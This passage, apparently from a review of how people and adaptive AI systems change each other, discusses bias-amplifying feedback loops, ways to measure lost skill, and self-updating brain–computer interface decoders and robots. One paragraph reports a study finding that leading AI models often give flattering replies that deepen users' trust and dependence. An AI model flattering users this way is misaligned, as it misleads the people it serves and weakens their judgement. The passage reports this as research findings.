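They state that the user's effort rises with the model's capability, *θ*, but their formula implies that it does so only until *θs* reaches about 2.7 times *k*. If *s* is 1 and *k* is 0.1, raising *θ* from 0.15 to 0.25 increases her effort from 2.7 to 3.7. Raising *θ* further to 1 reduces her effort to 2.3, although the quality of the result still improves from 0.6 to 0.9. The longer prompts suggest that DALL-E users were still in the range where effort rises, but a user of a much better model might write less and so get less practice.

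### Judgement, reliance and lost skill

An AI system trained on people's judgements can also change those judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with biased AI systems made people more biased. This effect was significantly larger than the effect of interacting with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference to both AI systems' tendency to amplify bias and the way people perceive those systems.

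Invented figures show how such a loop could work. Suppose loan officers call 55% of applications risky when only 50% are. A program trained on their decisions triples the 5-point excess and calls 65% risky. If the officers then move a fifth of the way towards the program's rate, they call 57% risky. After two more rounds of training and advice, they call about 64% risky. Advice from a colleague who shared their original bias would have left them at 55%. A system that kept learning from the officers would treat each shift as new information about which loans are risky.

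The officers might only be deferring to the program. If so, they should go back to judging as they did before when it is switched off. Researchers can check this by having people judge new cases without it afterwards.

Growing reliance is easier to observe than a loss of skill. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering replies are common across leading AI models. These replies made people trust and depend on the AI more, and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with someone else. These changes in beliefs and judgement don't show that anyone became less able to do a task.

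To measure lost skill, researchers have to test people without the assistant. Suppose a writer scores 70 alone and 85 with an assistant. A year later, she scores 62 alone and 90 with it. The company's records would show her improving because they contain only assisted work. A proper trial would randomly assign some writers to work without the assistant for the year, then test everyone without it. If the unassisted group had risen from 70 to 73, the assistant would have lowered her score alone by about 11 points. Whether that loss matters depends partly on how often she will have to write alone.

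### Keeping up with the user

A designer can respond to drift by updating the model while people use it. *Adaptive LDA Classifier Enhances Real-Time Control of an EEG Brain–Computer Interface* compares a self-updating decoder with a fixed one, as people imagined speaking syllables. The researchers also analysed both sets of recordings with the same kind of fixed classifier, so that any gain would reflect clearer brain signals. Accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points between training and live use with the updating decoder and by 3.5 points with the fixed one. The difference suggests that updating helped people learn, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

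Updating a machine can also make it harder for people to learn. Suppose a cursor lands 10 millimetres too far right. If either the user or the decoder corrects for this, the next attempt will be accurate, but if both make the full correction, it will land 10 millimetres too far left. Repeated retraining can overshoot in the same way. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues from theory that, with the right fixed decoder, the user's learning alone is enough to reach the best performance. The designer still has to find that decoder. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that simpler robots may work better if people find them easier to teach.

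Another remedy is to model how the user will respond. In *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, three participants in a clinical trial moved a cursor under various speed and smoothing settings. A model of how each participant steered predicted how performance would change in held-out data. The researchers also used the model to design a new speed rule, which helped two participants reach targets faster than an optimised standard decoder did. This is better evidence than a good fit to old recordings, because people used the changed decoder. But the sample was tiny, and a model of how someone steers today may not predict what she will learn over several months.

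Nikolaidis's robot studies provide evidence from more people that even a crude model of adaptation can help, as long as people's willingness to adapt is stable. The difference in how people responded to silent and talking robots shows how easily a change in design can change that willingness.

Deliberately varying the machine's behaviour can reveal what a user would do in conditions she wouldn't otherwise meet. The robot arm did this on a small scale when it first moved straight ahead, between the two bottles, to test whether the user would follow. The brain-computer interface researchers varied the decoder's settings, which gave their model data to learn from. The evidence for cars that test other drivers comes only from simulation, and braking in front of someone to learn her preferred speed puts her at risk. Small random variations in a few settings are safer, but they reveal little about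 how people would respond to a large change. People may also learn to recognise the tests. A user who discovers that the arm gives way after three refusals has a reason to refuse three times, even if she would otherwise have followed it.
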